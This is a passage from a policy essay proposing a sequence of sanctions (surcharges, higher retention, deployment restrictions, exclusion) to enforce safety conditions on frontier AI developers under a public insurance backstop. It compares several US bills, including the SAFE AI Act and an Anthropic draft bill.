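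The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would come closest to covering the gaps in the four sanctions. The representatives published an outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before internal as well as public use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would make it easier to collect a retention.

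The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as effectively letting the office ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. But if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its other measures would not apply until July 2028, and developers could have replaced their current models several times by then.

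Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). Skipping a safety test would probably not meet this standard, because without the test nobody knows how dangerous the model is. By skipping a test, a developer could therefore break an important condition and also make it harder for the government to justify blocking the model.

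Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the court would not defer to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode points out that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators without licenses or standards to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

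Anthropic responds that its draft gives the government the power to block or deter dangerous deployments, and calls the measures sensible. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised after the criticism to revise the language overriding state law.

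The events of June make it easier to understand why the company wants a judge to decide, since a court would have made Commerce explain what was wrong with Fable 5. But if a case takes 30 days and the judge grants no temporary order, a dangerous model could stay available throughout. ARI proposes that an emergency order take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during a fast court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

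Under ARI's version, a month's delay hurts the developer instead of the public. That seems better for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because the developer can recover from losing a month of sales. The 72-hour limit also gives officials a reason to gather evidence before they act.

### A sequence with deadlines

A backstop statute could combine the four sanctions as follows. The deadlines are illustrative and are shorter than those for banks because a developer may replace its models within months.

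| Step | When it applies | What must happen | What officials may decide | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remediation plan | From notice of the breach (day 0) | The developer adds no customers to the model involved, files a plan within 15 days, and gets an answer within another 15 | The contents of the plan | An independent reviewer checks disputed facts within 10 days |
| 2. Surcharge | Day 0 if the developer chose to breach; otherwise day 30 if the breach continues | The developer pays the published charge into escrow | A discount for prompt self-reporting of an accidental breach | After payment, with a refund and interest if the developer wins |
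| 3. Higher retention | Day 60 | The retention doubles, and the developer posts collateral within 30 days | Installments for a developer that full payment would bankrupt | Hearing within 30 days, with the higher retention in force |
| 4. Deployment restriction | Day 90, or at once in an emergency | The developer may not release new models, or use them internally except for safety testing | Limits on existing models | Court ruling within 30 days; an emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
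| 5. Exclusion for new models | Day 180 | New models lose eligibility for at least a year, and the law bars their release and ordinary internal use | A delay of up to 90 days at a time, with published reasons | Full hearing and court review, with step 4 still in force |

Suppose the developer receives notice on March 1. It skipped the test deliberately, so it owes the $400 million charge immediately, and its plan is due on March 16. If it passes the test and completes the repairs by April 20, its retention never rises and it can release its next model on time. It will still have paid $100 million more than it saved by skipping the test.

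If the developer does nothing, its retention doubles on April 30 and it must post $5 billion of collateral by May 30. From that day it can't release its next model, and on August 28 it is excluded. Three months without the new model would cost it about $1.7 billion of revenue at the rate in the first table, compared with about $49 million for tying up the collateral over the same period. Most of the pressure in the later steps therefore comes from the deployment restriction.

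The charge, the ban on new customers and the higher retention on day 60 all take effect without an official's decision, which should keep the chance of a penalty high once a verifier has certified the breach. Officials have more freedom over existing models, where a mistake could cut off thousands of businesses. Days in breach would add up over any two-year period, so a developer that repaired a fault on day 50 and broke the condition again a year later would have only ten days before its retention doubled.

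Appeals are faster for restrictions than for charges because the government can refund money but can't undo the loss of customers to rivals. A developer that wins an appeal against a surcharge gets its $400 million back with interest, but after even a month under a deployment restriction, a developer may have lost a lead that a court order can't restore.

The fixed dates could also lead to restrictions on developers that have not been neglectful, because some security weaknesses take more than 90 days to repair even with honest effort. Officials could accept a later date in the plan at step 1 if the plan protects users in the meantime. This flexibility would create an opportunity for forbearance, so the authority should publish the new date and the reasons for it, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

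### What happens to victims after exclusion

Exclusion in this sequence applies only to new models. Public cover continues for models the developer had already released, much as a bank's existing deposits stay insured for a time after it loses its deposit insurance. The developer keeps paying premiums for those models. If one of them causes a $30 billion loss the year after the exclusion, the victims have the same protection as before.

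Separating old cover from new is harder for models than for deposits. A developer can make an old model much more capable through further training, then argue that the old cover still applies. The statute could treat any update that crosses a capability threshold as a new model while allowing security repairs. A loss may also involve several models, for example when an old model hands a task to a new one that then attacks a hospital's computers. Victims should not have to wait for payment while lawyers argue over which model caused the loss.

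The simplest solution is to separate the victims' cover from the developer's protection. If the developer releases a new model illegally and it causes harm, the government pays the victims, so the exclusion doesn't leave them worse off, and can recover the full amount from the developer. The developer loses its protection against large claims, but that matters little to a developer that couldn't pay them anyway, so the ban on release has to be the real penalty.

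Cover for existing models must also last beyond their commercial life, because criminals could keep a stolen copy for years after the developer withdraws the original. Each year's premium could include a contribution toward these later losses, since an excluded developer that goes bankrupt will pay nothing more.

### Whether developers must take part

In a voluntary backstop, a developer can respond to a sanction by leaving. Suppose public cover is worth $260 million a year to a developer, the premium is $200 million, and staying brings no other benefits. A $100 million surcharge would raise the price above what the cover is worth, so the developer would leave. The largest surcharge it would accept is $60 million, far less than the $300 million it saved by skipping a required test.

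Judgment-proof developers would be the first to leave the backstop. Paying the retention would bankrupt them, so the cover above it would help their victims but would not save the company. They would join only if their customers, lenders or the government insisted.

A voluntary program could make leaving more expensive. It might require developers to commit for five years and post a deposit that they forfeit if they leave during a sanction. The government could also buy AI services only from covered developers. These measures would keep developers in the program once they had joined, but they might deter risky ones from joining, because a developer that planned to skip tests would risk losing its deposit.

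A formally voluntary program can still constrain developers. The June executive order described participation as voluntary, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request, just after Commerce had used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. Fear of similar action may also lead developers to cooperate with a voluntary backstop, but their cooperation would then depend on a separate legal power that a later administration may not use.

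Compulsory cover prevents developers from leaving, but the law would have to define who must join. ARI's plan covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The requirement should also apply to foreign companies that sell such models in the United States, or a developer could escape it by moving its headquarters. The requirement could not reach everyone who downloads a foreign model whose weights are public.

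Even where cover is compulsory, excluding a developer from it has little effect if the developer can keep operating uninsured. A fine for being uninsured would help only if it were higher than the combined cost of the premium and meeting the conditions. The law therefore has to bar an excluded developer from releasing new models or using them internally.

A ban on all of a leading developer's models would again make officials reluctant to impose the penalty. Limiting the ban to new models reduces the immediate damage because customers keep the tools they have, while the developer falls further behind its rivals each month.

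Congress could enforce such a ban by requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act proposes. It could make current public cover a condition of approval, so that an excluded developer's application would fail even if regulators had not found its new model dangerous. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would need a similar rule, since their blocking powers target dangerous models and an excluded developer's next model might pass its tests.
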